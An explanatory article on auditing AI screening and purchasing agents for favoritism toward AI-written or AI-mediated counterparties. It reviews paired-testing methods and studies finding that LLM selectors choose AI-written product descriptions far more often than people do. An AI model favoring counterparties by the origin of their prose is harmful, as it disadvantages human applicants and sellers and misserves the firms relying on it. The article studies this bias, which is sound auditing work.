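# Auditing whether AI agents favor AI-mediated counterparties in economic transactions

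## What counts as favoring AI-mediated counterparties

Some employers, buyers and lenders now use AI software for the initial screening of people and firms who want to deal with them. Those people and firms also use AI, to write their applications and offers or to deal on their behalf. An audit for favoritism tests whether the screening software treats a counterparty differently because AI wrote the counterparty's text or acts for them.

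An accountant with six years' experience applies for a job with a résumé that opens with a summary of about seventy words, written by the accountant. A second version lists the same jobs, dates, certificates and skills, but its summary was written from the rest of the page by a large language model (LLM), a model trained on text that can write, compare and score documents. The employer's screening software reads both versions and passes one to a recruiter. If it picks the LLM's version far more often, and does the same for hundreds of other accountants, teachers and cooks, then who gets an interview depends on the wording, because nothing else differs within each pair. The LLM's wording may simply be better, and most of the evidence does not rule this out. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) uses pairs of this kind, built from 2,245 résumés that people wrote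 before LLMs were in wide use.

The screening software here is an AI agent, meaning a system built on an LLM that makes decisions or takes actions for a person or firm. It is also the evaluator, the model or person that chooses among the applications or scores them. The LLM that wrote the summary is the writer model. The accountant counts as an AI-mediated counterparty when an LLM writes the summary, and so does a seller or borrower who uses an AI agent to deal on their behalf.

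SHRM, the American association of human resources professionals, surveyed more than 1,700 of them in December 2025, and 27% reported AI use in recruiting. That figure includes tasks such as scheduling interviews, so although SHRM (2026) lists résumé screening among the common uses, the share of employers whose software screens applicants is presumably below 27%. On the applicants' side, LinkedIn surveyed 19,113 consumers worldwide, and Fortune (2026) reports that a majority of the applicants who responded had used AI in their job search or planned to.

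People don't always follow through on their plans, so a count of actual cover letters is a useful check, even an older one. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) covers Freelancer, an online marketplace that in April 2023 gave its workers a tool for drafting cover letters from the client's job description. Of the eligible users, 64.6% tried the tool at least once, and it was used for 16.8% of all cover letters after the launch. That share excludes letters that people drafted in ChatGPT and pasted in. Freelancer reasonably calls its tool a "bid writer", since the client is buying a service, so the figure describes sellers as much as job applicants.

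Workers on Freelancer could also edit the AI draft before sending it, so the final text could be partly AI-written and partly human-written. Experiments mostly avoid this mix by comparing a passage written entirely by a human with one generated entirely by AI.

LLMs can also be on both sides of a purchase, when a seller has an LLM write the advertisement and the buyer asks an AI assistant which product to get. One experiment in *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) used this situation. Xu and colleagues point to other cases. People polish social media posts with LLMs, while platforms use LLMs to moderate posts. Researchers submit LLM-edited manuscripts to journals that are trying out LLM-assisted review.

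### Three questions that get run together

"AI favors AI" can mean at least three things.

An agent prefers AI-written text if it tends to choose an AI-written version over a human-written version of the same facts when nobody has told it who wrote which. Laurito and colleagues tested for this preference and found more of it in LLMs than in people. They never told the models who wrote each version, which left only style to go on, and they did not assume that the models recognized the authorship.

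Self-preference is the extra favor an evaluator shows toward text written by its own model, beyond any it shows toward AI text in general.

The label effect is the change in the agent's decision when the agent is told that the author or counterparty is an AI, while the text, the price and everything else stay fixed. The label need not be true, so a researcher can attach "written by AI" to a human's letter and see whether the decision changes.

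For a given agent, the answer could be yes to any one of these questions and no to the other two. The table shows invented numbers for three hypothetical agents. A rate of 50% means the agent is indifferent. The first two columns of figures come from comparisons without labels.

| Agent | Picks another model's version over the human's | Picks its own model's version over the human's | Change in the AI version's rate once labels state who is an AI | What the agent shows |
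|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 70% | none | Preference for AI-written text |
| B | 50% | 70% | none | Self-preference |
| C | 50% | 50% | 20 points up | Label effect |

If an auditor tests each agent only on its own model's text against human text, without labels, agents A and B both score 70% and the auditor cannot tell them apart. Agent C scores 50% and passes.

The same confusion appears in the literature. Xu and colleagues use "self-preference" both when a model favors its own text over a human's and when it favors its own text over another model's. But GPT-4o, one of the models they tested, strongly favored its own summaries over human ones and showed no consistent preference between its own and other models' summaries. That looks much more like Agent A than Agent B, so "self-preference" seems the wrong name for it.

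Agent B's row isn't enough to establish self-preference, because B's model may just be the better writer. Comparing its judgments with those of other evaluators can test this. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had nine evaluator models score cover letters from eleven writer models. If all nine score one writer's letters highly, that writer's high rank doesn't depend on who is judging. Self-preference is the extent to which a model scores its own letters higher than the other evaluators do. Every letter came from an LLM, though, so the study can't show whether any of the nine would prefer an LLM's letter to a person's.

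Labels that name a particular model instead of just "AI" add a complication, because a reaction to "Claude" or "Gemini" is not obviously a reaction to AI in general. Pagan and colleagues cite experiments by Saraf and colleagues in which a tag with a model's name shifted choices regardless of who had written the text.

If the employer's agent resembles A, the accountant can use almost any LLM. If it resembles B, the accountant has to guess which model the employer runs. If it resembles C, the choice of writing tool doesn't matter, but disclosing the use of AI does. A rule requiring applicants to declare their use of AI would then trigger an effect that did not appear in an unlabeled test.

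### Taste and evidence

Economists have two standard accounts of why a decision-maker would treat equally good candidates from two groups differently.

Taste-based discrimination is a cost that the decision-maker attaches to the group itself. The idea comes from Gary Becker's *The Economics of Discrimination*, in which an employer who dislikes a group acts as though its members' wage were $w(1+d)$ rather than $w$, where $d$ measures the strength of the distaste. Suppose two sellers offer a purchasing agent identical goods at $1,000, one dealing in person and one through an AI agent. If the purchasing agent has $d = 0.05$ against humans, it treats the human's offer as if it cost $1,050. Even if its beliefs about the goods are accurate, it will then buy from the AI-represented seller at any price up to $1,050, wasting up to $50 of its owner's money.

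In statistical discrimination, which Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow worked out in the early 1970s, the decision-maker has no such distaste. It cannot observe quality directly, so it uses group membership as evidence. In the simplest version the estimate of a candidate's quality is

$$\hat{q} = \gamma s + (1-\gamma)\mu_g$$

where $s$ is the score that the application earns on its face, $\mu_g$ is the average quality that the evaluator expects from group $g$, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is how far the evaluator trusts the score. Say two letters both earn 70 and $\gamma$ is 0.6. If the evaluator expects an average of 60 from people who apply with AI and 50 from people who do not, it rates the first candidate at 66 and the second at 62. As $\gamma$ approaches 1 the gap closes, because an evaluator that can see quality has no use for averages. A taste would survive full information.

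The formula could easily produce an inference that counts against AI. A good cover letter used to be some evidence of a good candidate, partly because it took effort and skill to write. Pagan and colleagues cite work by Galdin and Silbert, also on Freelancer, which found that widespread AI use destroyed much of that value as evidence. An evaluator that understood this would lower $\gamma$ for AI-written letters. If it lowered $\gamma$ to 0.3 and expected an average of 50 for both groups, it would estimate 56 for the AI-written letter that earned 70, against 62 for the human one. So a well-informed statistical discriminator might mark AI-written applications down, and there must be some other reason if an agent marks them up.

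An LLM pays no wages, and we need not suppose that it dislikes anyone, but both accounts have counterparts in its behavior. A taste would correspond to a tilt in its choices that remains even when it has all the relevant facts about the options. Statistical discrimination would correspond to a learned association between a certain kind of prose and quality, which might affect its choices without appearing in its output as a stated belief. Laurito and colleagues draw nearly the same distinction. On their view, an LLM that favors LLM-written pitches either has a brute preference that does not serve its task or is treating the style of the pitch as evidence about the goods. They think the second is usually a mistake, a sort of halo effect, because a fluent description does not make a kettle any better. That presumption seems right for kettles, but it is weaker for a job that consists largely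 of writing.

In Becker's account, an employer pays for his own distaste, but a firm that delegates purchasing to a biased AI agent pays for a bias that it does not share and may not know about.

An auditor observes an agent's decisions, not their causes, so "favor" describes a difference in treatment and implies no motive. An agent favors one party over another if it accepts that party more often, ranks it higher or pays it more when the two differ only in AI mediation. Laurito and colleagues use "discrimination" more narrowly, for consequential choices that depend on who the candidate is but not on anything relevant to the choice. Under that definition, acting on an accurate statistical inference would not count as discrimination, though it would still count as favoring. Neither word settles whether the treatment is legal, and Pagan and colleagues note that users of a particular writing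 tool are not a legally protected group.

It is also not certain which trait the agent responds to. Human prose carries traces of the writer's class, schooling and nationality that LLM prose mostly lacks. Laurito and colleagues concede that what they call an antihuman bias could consist partly of familiar social biases triggered by these traces in some human texts. If so, it would most hurt the human writers who already face such biases elsewhere.

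### Two proposed harms

Laurito and colleagues hypothesize two ways in which a preference for AI-written text could hurt people on a large scale. Their experiments recorded choices between pairs of texts and did not directly measure incomes or market shares.

"AI–AI bias: Large language models favor communications generated by large language models" calls one of the harms a "gate tax". In this scenario, AI remains mostly an assistant, and companies and institutions that receive many pitches use an LLM to sort them. The LLM favors pitches written with help from a leading model, so access to such a model becomes part of the cost of being considered. People who cannot or will not pay fall behind, which widens the existing gap in access to technology. People who do pay also lose, because they are spending money to make up for a defect in someone else's software.

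The size of this tax depends on what a good enough writing tool costs. If a free chatbot produces letters that screening agents rate as highly as any others, the financial part of the tax is close to zero, and the rest falls on people who lack the skill or desire to use one. Pagan and colleagues argue that applicants without paid access must rely on small models running on their own computers, whose letters the evaluators rate lowest. But hosted chatbots also have free versions, so this probably overstates poor applicants' disadvantage. They are more convincing on the broader point that when evaluators favor some writer models over others, using AI is no longer enough and applicants have to use a favored model.

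The other proposed harm is the exclusion of people who deal without AI. In a scenario that Laurito and colleagues call speculative, AI agents, or firms built closely around proprietary models, act in the economy on their own account, and everyone else may lack access to the best text generation. If such agents prefer offers that read like AI output, they could gradually come to trade mainly with one another, leaving humans with a shrinking share of the business. Unlike the gate tax, this harm requires the preference to carry over from short descriptions to whole trading relationships, and to persist when the agents have other information about their partners, such as price and delivery record.

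Competition may not remove a preference like this. Becker's work suggests that it would, because bias costs employers money and, under perfect competition, its effect disappears over time. Laurito and colleagues reply that bias can persist in later economic models, which allow for market friction or limited rationality. AI could also weaken the correction, which relies on unbiased rivals hiring the people others pass over. If most firms in an industry screen with the same few AI models, such rivals may be scarce.

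A persistent bias could also compound. People who lose contracts have less capital to compete for the next ones, and agents that deal mostly with each other build networks that are hard for outsiders to enter. Laurito and colleagues add that gaps which began as bias can become grounds for statistically valid discrimination. For example, if an agent wrongly judged human-written offers to be weaker, the people making them would eventually lose enough business that their offers became weaker.

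## Paired testing of human employers, lenders and sellers

In a paired test of discrimination, a researcher invents two applicants who match in everything relevant except one trait, sends both to the same decision-maker and compares the answers. The matching is needed because real applicants from two groups may also differ in ways that matter to an employer and that no dataset records, so comparing their success rates reveals little about discrimination. American fair housing groups have used paired tests since the 1960s to investigate complaints. Social scientists adapted them to measure how common discrimination is, and extended them to employers, lenders and car dealers.

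### Live testers

In a housing test, researchers recruit two people, say one Black and one white, and give them the same income, family circumstances and rental history on paper. Both learn to ask the same questions. They visit the same agent separately, in random order, and each writes up the visit without seeing the other's report.

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) describes its four national paired-testing studies in *Paired Testing and the Housing Discrimination Studies* (2014). The 2012 study ran 8,047 paired tests in 28 metropolitan areas. Housing agents rarely refused outright to see a minority tester, but Black homebuyers learned of 17% fewer homes than their white partners and saw almost 18% fewer. A buyer who sees four homes instead of five has no reason to complain, so the difference becomes apparent only when someone compares the two testers' reports.

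Lenders are harder to test because it is illegal to put false information in a loan application. Testers can still inquire about a mortgage, and the US National Research Council's *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004) lists studies that compared how lenders behave at this stage. But testers have to stop before applying, so the method cannot test approval decisions or the terms of actual loans.

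In *Race and Gender Discrimination in Bargaining for a New Car*, Ayres and Siegelman (1995) had testers carry out whole negotiations. Thirty-eight testers made 153 pairs of visits to randomly chosen dealerships around Chicago, and one tester in each pair was a white man. All the testers were between 28 and 32, wore similar clothes, arrived in similar rented cars and said that they could provide their own financing. They followed a script in which they waited for the dealer's price, answered five minutes later with an estimate of what the car had cost the dealer, and then raised their bid by a formula. The formula was to split the difference at some dealerships and, at others, to close 20% of the gap between the previous bid and the sticker price. The session ended when the dealer tried to accept a bid or refused to go on, and the tester left without buying. Testers were told only that the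 study concerned how sellers negotiate, not that it was about discrimination or that a partner would visit the same dealer.

In their final offers, dealers asked Black men for about $1,100 more than white men, Black women for $410 more and white women for $92 more. The $92 difference could easily be due to chance. In 43.5% of the pairs, the dealer's opening offer to the white man was lower than the price his partner reached after an average of 45 minutes of bargaining.

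*Dealer Price Discrimination in New Car Purchases* (Goldberg, 1996) used survey data on what buyers had paid and found that their personal characteristics did not explain the discounts they got. Goldberg reconciles this with Ayres and Siegelman's test results by looking at the spread of discounts as well as the average. Ayres and Siegelman had already explained that if a few members of a group will pay a very large markup, a dealer can profit by opening high with everyone in that group, even when most of them would pay less than other customers. Buyers who reject the opening offer can bargain harder than the test script allowed or go elsewhere, so the average price paid may look fair. A scripted test measures treatment before people adapt to it, so its results need not match what they pay.

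### Written applications

Two testers never behave identically, however well researchers train them. *Detecting Discrimination* (Heckman, 1998) reprints the results of several job audits, broken down by pair of testers, and the Denver audit shows how much one pair can affect the results. In that pair's 53 applications, the Black tester alone got the job ten times and the white tester alone never did. In the other four pairs combined, the white tester alone got the job seven times and the Black tester alone twice. The employers that the one pair visited may have preferred Black applicants, but it is at least as likely that they liked one of the two people better.

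Testers may also behave in line with what they expect to find. Neumark (2012), in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, notes that the training for one prominent set of job audits included a warning about "the pervasive problem of discrimination in the United States".

In a correspondence experiment, researchers send written applications from fictitious people instead of using testers. The name at the top of each application signals the trait. Researchers assign the names at random, so neither group's applications are better on average.

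The best-known example is Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). They answered help-wanted advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers, usually sending four résumés per job, two strong and two weaker. Within each quality level, one résumé had a name common among white Americans and the other a name common among Black Americans. Résumés with white names received 50% more callbacks. In Neumark's reanalysis of 4,784 of these applications, the callback rate was 9.65% for white names and about 3 percentage points lower for Black names.

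Magnus Carlsson and Dan-Olof Rooth ran a similar experiment in Sweden in 2005 and 2006, with Swedish and Middle Eastern names. Neumark and Rich (2019) re-estimated the results from the original data in *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?* The callback rate was 26.9% for Swedish names and 9.5 percentage points lower for Middle Eastern names. That gap is three times the American one in percentage points, but the baseline callback rate was also higher in Sweden, and minority names received about a third fewer callbacks in both countries.

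Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies, or about 770 to each. Black names reduced the chance of hearing from an employer by an average of 2.1 percentage points compared with white names. With so many applications per company, they could estimate how much this gap varied between companies. The standard deviation was 1.9 points, almost as large as the average gap, so some large employers must have had gaps close to zero.

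They found no statistically significant average gap between men and women, but the gap's standard deviation across companies was 2.7 points. J-PAL's *Characterizing Firm-Level Discrimination in the United States*, a summary by a research center that promotes randomized experiments, explains that some firms favored women and others favored men. An auditor who tested a dozen AI agents and published only the average could hide the same pattern.

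A name is an imperfect signal of race because it may also suggest social class. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that employers were inferring class. The National Research Council was less satisfied with their checks, which did not settle whether people with distinctively Black names differ from Black Americans in general.

### Counting the pairs

Suppose a researcher sends out $n$ pairs, each with a version A and a version B. Let $b$ be the number of pairs in which only A succeeds and $c$ the number in which only B does. These are the discordant pairs. In the rest, both versions succeed or both fail. Three statistics summarize the result:

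$$\text{net gap} = \frac{b-c}{n} \qquad \text{discordant share} = \frac{b+c}{n} \qquad \text{McNemar's test} = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

The net gap equals A's success rate minus B's, because a pair in which both succeed adds equally to each rate. McNemar's test checks whether the gap could be due to chance. If the version made no difference, each discordant pair would be as likely to favor A as B. In a reasonably large test, the statistic would then exceed 3.84 by chance about one time in twenty.

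Heckman gives the counts for two job audits that the Urban Institute, a research organization in Washington, ran with Black and white testers:

| | Chicago | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs ($n$) | 197 | 241 |
| Both got the job | 22 | 40 |
| Neither got the job | 147 | 141 |
| Only the white tester got it ($b$) | 19 | 46 |
| Only the Black tester got it ($c$) | 9 | 14 |
| Net gap | 5.1% | 13.3% |
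| Discordant share | 14.2% | 24.9% |
| McNemar's test | 3.6 | 17.1 |

Chicago's figure falls just short of 3.84, while chance would produce one as large as Washington's less than once in 10,000 tries. Both calculations treat every pair of applications as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The same few people applied dozens of times each, and the Denver results show that one pair of testers can substantially change a total.

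Heckman sees only a slight preference for white applicants in these audits, and points out that Chicago employers treated the two testers alike about 86% of the time. But in most of those cases neither tester got the job, so the employer did not choose between them. At least one tester got the job in 50 of the Chicago pairs. Only the white tester got it in 19 of those pairs, and only the Black tester in 9.

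The discordant share overstates discrimination when decisions are noisy. An evaluator who accepts 30% of files at random, regardless of the trait, accepts only version A in 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% of pairs and only version B in another 21%. The discordant share is then 42%, although the evaluator favors neither version and the net gap is zero.

Housing researchers often report a "gross" measure, $b/n$, which has the same flaw. In a HUD study of rental inquiries by email, with 6,833 pairs, landlords favored heterosexual couples over gay couples in 15.9% of tests and over lesbian couples in 15.6%. These gross rates suggest that the two groups face similar treatment, but the net gaps were smaller, and only the gap for gay couples was statistically significant.

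Subtracting $c$ estimates the noise by assuming that every test that favors the minority tester does so by accident. Sending two testers of the same race estimates it more directly. *Discrimination in Metropolitan Housing Markets*, on HUD's 2000 study, describes "triad" tests in which three people ask about the same advertisement and two of them share a race, so any difference between those two must come from something other than race.

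The net gap can also be too small. *Measuring Housing Discrimination in a National Study* (National Research Council, 2002) points out that some of the cases subtracted to get the net gap may not be due to chance. For example, an agent who steers white buyers away from a mostly Black neighborhood will show a home there to the Black tester but not to the white tester. This counts as favorable treatment of the Black tester and cancels a case of discrimination elsewhere. This is a reason to publish $b$ and $c$ as well as the net gap.

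### When one group is more varied than the other

In 1993 James Heckman and Peter Siegelman pointed out that a perfectly matched correspondence experiment can still show a gap where there is no discrimination. This can happen even if the two groups are equally good on average, both in what the application shows and in what it leaves out, and the employer knows they are.

Assume that an employer accepts anyone whose total quality clears a bar. Part of that quality, $x$, is on the page, and the researcher sets it to the same level for everyone. The rest is not. Say it follows a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of $\sigma_g$ in group $g$. If the bar is at $t$, the chance of acceptance is

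$$\Phi\left(\frac{x + \delta_g - t}{\sigma_g}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\delta_g$ is any bonus or penalty that the employer applies to the group. Discrimination in the ordinary sense means that $\delta_g$ is not zero.

In the next example, the hidden part has a standard deviation of 1.2 in one group and 0.8 in the other, and neither group gets a bonus or penalty. If the files are one unit below the bar, an applicant needs an unusually good hidden part to pass, and the more varied group has more such applicants. If the files are one unit above the bar, only applicants with an unusually bad hidden part are rejected, and the more varied group has more of those too. The last column adds an employer who penalizes the more varied group by 0.2 units.

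| Quality on the page | Standard deviation 0.8 | Standard deviation 1.2 | Standard deviation 1.2, docked 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit below the bar | 11% | 20% | 16% |
| One unit above the bar | 89% | 80% | 75% |

With no discrimination, the more varied group is 9 points ahead when the test uses weak files and 9 points behind when it uses strong ones. The error in the last column is arguably worse. There, the employer is penalizing the more varied group, yet a researcher who used only weak files would find that group ahead, by 16% to 11%, and report discrimination in its favor.

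Heckman suggests that the racial gaps in the job audits may simply reflect how qualified the researchers made the invented applicants. This is hard to check because, as Neumark points out, nobody has a good way to compare those applicants with the real people who apply for the same jobs. It is therefore unclear whether the invented applicants were above or below employers' hiring standards.

Neumark's correction needs applications at more than one quality level, but the researcher doesn't need to know where the bar is. In the table, moving from weak files to strong ones raises the less varied group's acceptance from 11% to 89%. On a bell curve, that is a move of 2.5 standard deviations, from 1.25 below the middle to 1.25 above. The files improved by two units, so one standard deviation in this group is 2/2.5 = 0.8 units. The docked group's acceptance rises from 16% to 75%, which is a move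 from 1.0 standard deviations below the middle to 0.67 above. That is 1.67 in all, so its standard deviation is 2/1.67 = 1.2 units. The midpoint of its two positions is 0.17 standard deviations below the middle, while the other group's midpoint is exactly at the middle. Multiplying 0.17 by 1.2 gives the penalty, 0.2 units.

The method assumes that employers use a bar and that the hidden part of quality follows a distribution the researcher specifies in advance, such as a bell curve. Most importantly, it assumes that a qualification adds the same amount to perceived quality in both groups. If employers think less of a degree when a Black applicant holds it, that will appear in the calculation as a difference in spread. Researchers can partly check this if the study includes several qualifications, because a difference in spread should shrink all their effects by the same proportion.

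Neumark applied the correction to Bertrand and Mullainathan's data, which included both stronger and weaker résumés, as the method requires. Stronger résumés raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white names but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names. Under the model's assumptions, the smaller increase means employers see Black applicants as the more varied group. The résumés also appear to have been below the standard employers wanted, so this perceived variation helped Black applicants and hid part of the penalty. The correction raises the estimated penalty from 3.0 percentage points to between 5.4 and 8.6, depending on the specification. The corrected estimates are much less certain, with standard errors of about 4 points instead of 0.6, and the estimated difference in variation between the groups is not statistically significant.

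Neumark and Rich applied the same correction to all ten studies they could find with suitable data. The housing results held up, but just over half of the labor-market estimates fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign. Loss of significance should count for less than the other two changes, because the correction makes every estimate less precise even when there is nothing to correct. Still, the hiring experiments are weaker evidence than their near-unanimous results suggest.

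AI-written applications could easily differ from human ones in spread as well as in average quality. People's cover letters range from superb to careless, and an LLM that rewrites them all will probably make them more uniform. Suppose that human and AI letters have the same average quality, with standard deviations of 1.2 and 0.8, and that a screening agent has no preference for either. If the agent's bar is one unit above the average, as it might be for a sought-after job, it passes 20% of the human letters and 11% of the AI ones. If the bar is one unit below, it passes 80% of the human letters and 89% of the AI ones. The same agent would seem biased against AI in an audit that used the higher bar and biased toward it in an audit that used the lower one.

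Neumark's correction may not fully apply here. An evaluator that trusts claims less when the prose is AI-written would give less credit for the same certificate, which breaks the correction's assumption about qualifications. The problem it addresses comes from the yes-or-no decision, and Neumark notes that it is simpler to deal with when the outcome is continuous, like the price of a car. Much screening software produces a score before it accepts or rejects anyone, so an auditor who can see the scores should compare those.

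### Testing an AI agent instead of a person

An employer who received the same résumé twice under different names would notice, so Bertrand and Mullainathan had to use different résumés for each job and rely on the differences averaging out. Ayres and Siegelman's testers usually visited a dealer a few days apart, and the dealer's circumstances could change in that time. If an AI agent has no memory of earlier files, the auditor can submit both versions of one file many times under identical conditions. Repeated runs of an unchanged file measure the agent's randomness directly, much as the triad tests did for estate agents. If the agent keeps records between files, the auditor has to clear them first.

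The legal obstacle in lending is also smaller when a lender feeds invented applications to its own software, because this deceives nobody. The test can therefore continue through approval and loan terms.

Auditors can also test far more pairs on software than on human employers. Bertrand and Mullainathan would have needed about 190,000 applications, roughly forty times as many as they sent, to bring the standard error of Neumark's corrected estimate down to that of the uncorrected one. Sending that many is unlikely with human employers but feasible with software. Repeated runs can't replace new files, because a thousand runs on ten résumés only make the estimate for those ten more precise. With enough pairs, almost any gap becomes statistically significant. If 1,000 pairs out of 10,000 are discordant, a split of 531 to 469 is enough to pass McNemar's test, though the net gap is only 0.6 percentage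 points. The auditor should therefore decide beforehand how large a gap would matter.

It is harder to change one thing at a time when testing for AI mediation than when testing names. A researcher can change the name on a résumé and nothing else, but an LLM that rewrites a cover letter changes the vocabulary, sentence length and order of the facts, and it may turn "helped with the audit" into "led the audit". The new letter may also be better by any reasonable standard. A pair like this has more in common with two live testers than with two names on one résumé, because the researcher can match a list of facts but the evaluator also responds to things that are not on it. Heckman and Siegelman's criticism of testers, that even small leftover differences can decide the outcome once everything else is equal, applies here as well.

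Changing only a line that states who wrote the letter is the closest equivalent to swapping a name, but it measures the effect of the label rather than a preference for AI-written text.

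## Choices between human-written and AI-written descriptions

An LLM that rewrites a text changes more than who appears to have written it. In PNAS, Laurito and colleagues addressed this by controlling which facts the writer model was given and by showing people the same kinds of pairs of human-written and AI-written descriptions.

### Making the pairs

The human texts were 109 product descriptions from an e-commerce site, 100 abstracts of scientific papers and 250 film plot summaries from Wikipedia. A writer model wrote a competing version of each.

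For products, GPT-4 first reduced the seller's description to a structured list of features, and the writer model received only the title and this list. For papers, the writer model read the full text without the abstract and had to keep to a word limit, because its abstracts otherwise ran to two or three times the length of the human ones. For films, it received only the title and year. All the films came out before 2013, so a model could know the plots from its training data. The film pairs are still the least well matched, because the model might misremember a plot or pick different events from those in the human description.

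A selector model then received both versions and chose one. *AIs Favoring AIs*, an earlier version of the study that Laurito, Davis and colleagues presented at a 2024 workshop, covers only products and papers and includes the wording of those two prompts. For products, the researchers told the model that its client wanted a decision and that it had to pick one option even if the products were "more or less functionally identical". For papers, they asked which of the two would better suit a literature review. For films, added in the PNAS version, they asked which one to recommend for purchase.

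Laurito and colleagues intended models to choose between goods, not texts, but the product prompt makes this less clear than the other prompts do. It introduces the options as "product descriptions", and a model that treats the products as possibly identical has little except the prose on which to base its choice. If the products are identical, picking the one with the AI-written description costs the client nothing. The experiment can show which offer a model favors when the two are equal, but not how much extra it would pay for the one with the AI-written description, which is what Becker's $d$ measures.

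Each pair appeared twice, once in each order. The selector answered in free text, and a second query extracted the number of the item it had chosen. Answers with no clear choice counted as invalid and did not enter the percentages. The five models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B, all from 2023 or 2024. Each served as both writer and selector, which gives 25 writer-selector combinations per category.

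People judged only the texts by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The table shows how often people and LLMs chose the AI version.

| Category | Writer model | People | LLMs | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% | 53 |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% | 37 |
| Paper abstracts | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% | 17 |
| Paper abstracts | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% | 11 |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% | 12 |
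| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% | −1 |

GPT-4's text appealed to the selectors more than most other models' text did. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, rebuilt the results from the study's public data. Averaged across all 25 combinations in that reconstruction, the selectors chose the AI-written text about 78% of the time for products, 61% for abstracts and 63% for films.

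The data do not support the claim that models favor their own text over other models' text, despite the workshop version's subtitle, "Large Language Models Favor Their Own Generated Content". After adjusting for differences between writers and between selectors, Żatuchin found that selectors chose their own model's text 1.9 percentage points more often than other models' text, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. Of the 120 possible ways to shuffle the selectors' names, 17 produced a difference at least that large, so chance could reasonably explain the result. A true difference of five points would almost certainly have been detected. These models resemble the hypothetical Agent A, which favors AI text whichever model wrote it. Żatuchin runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands and discloses that the question bears on its business, but the counts are public,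 so anyone can repeat the calculation.

Sales talk doesn't seem to explain the product result either. For the workshop version, Laurito and colleagues tried two writing prompts, one for an advertisement attractive to buyers and one for a plain product listing. When GPT-4 was the selector, it chose its own advertisements in 88% of valid cases and its own plain listings in 87%. The smallest model they reported, Qwen1.5-4B, chose GPT-4's product texts only 53% to 56% of the time. It may have had little preference, or its choices may have been too inconsistent to show one.

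### The human comparison

An LLM that picks the AI version 70% of the time may be responding to a genuine sign that the item is better rather than showing bias. Laurito and colleagues assume that people would notice such a sign too, so they treat the rate at which people choose the AI version as an upper limit on what quality can explain, and count only the excess as bias. Under this rule, LLMs show no bias toward GPT-3.5's film summaries, although they chose them slightly more than half the time.

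One could reject the assumption because an LLM might detect real signs of quality that people miss, and the workshop version allows that LLMs could be "superhuman" shoppers. But it is hard to say what those signs would be when the AI description of a kettle comes from a list of features taken from the human one.

The product result is the strongest because people and LLMs had opposite preferences. Both preferred GPT-4's abstracts, LLMs more often than people, but that gap can arise even if their standards are the same. If the AI abstract is better in 80% of pairs, a judge who always notices will choose it 80% of the time. A judge with the same standards who gets tired and guesses on 60% of the pairs will choose it 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 80% = 62% of the time. Those figures are close to the 78% and 61% in the table. Guessing moves a judge's rate toward 50% but never past it, so it cannot explain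 why LLMs chose the AI product description 89% of the time and people 36%.

An abstract is also a sample of the paper's writing, so its style is fair evidence of how well the paper is written. In the workshop version, Laurito and colleagues called the product result a clear case of discrimination and the abstracts result inconclusive. In the PNAS version, they count the gaps in all three categories as evidence of bias. Their earlier caution about abstracts seems better founded, and it applies equally to the film results.

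Only 13 people rated the pairs, six for each category, and all were research assistants recruited through an online job board. If the six rated equal numbers of pairs, one person switching from always choosing the human version to always choosing the AI version would move the average by 17 points, which is the entire gap for GPT-4's abstracts. Closing the 53-point gap for GPT-4's product descriptions would take at least four such switches. The product gap is therefore unlikely to be due to which raters happened to be hired, but six research assistants are still a poor guide to how shoppers in general would choose.

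People could also answer that they had no preference. The workshop version includes these answers in the total used to calculate the human percentages, but excludes the LLMs' invalid answers. Of 279 human judgments on GPT-4's abstracts, 167 (the reported 60%) favored the AI version, 88 favored the human version and 24 favored neither. Excluding the 24 raises the figure to 65% and narrows the gap with the LLMs. The same change raises the figure for GPT-4's product descriptions only from 28% to 30%.

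In a letter to PNAS, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, Yu (2025) suggested that amateur human writing may be less polished, and asked for tests with expert-written texts. Yu also argued that the models might be responding to surface style, and that their preferences might reflect effective communication rather than prejudice. In *Reply to Yu et al*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) answered that online sellers often hire professional writers and that academics work hard on their abstracts. But this doesn't show that these 109 sellers hired professionals. The raters' choices are better evidence of the writing's quality, because people who preferred the sellers' descriptions presumably did not find them badly written.

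Kulveit and colleagues accept that the models may be reacting to a characteristic AI style, but say that the harm to human sellers would be the same. They also point out that prose that is effective only with AI readers is the problem they set out to study. They agree with Yu that the comparison needs a larger and more varied group of people.

### The position effect

LLMs that choose between two options often favor one because of its position in the prompt. If the human-written description always came second, a model that tends to pick the first option would appear to favor AI-written ones.

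Let $s$ be the share of choices in which a model takes the first option whatever it contains, and $p$ the rate at which it picks the AI version in the remaining choices. When every pair appears in both orders, the AI version comes first half the time, so the overall rate is

$$\text{observed rate} = \frac{s}{2} + (1-s)\,p$$

Laurito and colleagues give the example of a model that takes the first item 80% of the time, whatever its content, and picks the AI text in 90% of the remaining cases. If each pair is shown in both orders, the model picks the AI text 58% of the time (0.40 + 0.18). If the AI text always came first, the rate would be 98%, and if it always came second, 18%. Showing both orders keeps position from favoring either text. But choices based on position still split evenly between the two, so the more of them there are, the closer the result gets to 50%.

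These are the measured shares of choices that went to the first option, in tests on descriptions by GPT-4:

| Selector | Products | Paper abstracts | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73% | 58% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 57% | 40% | 54% |
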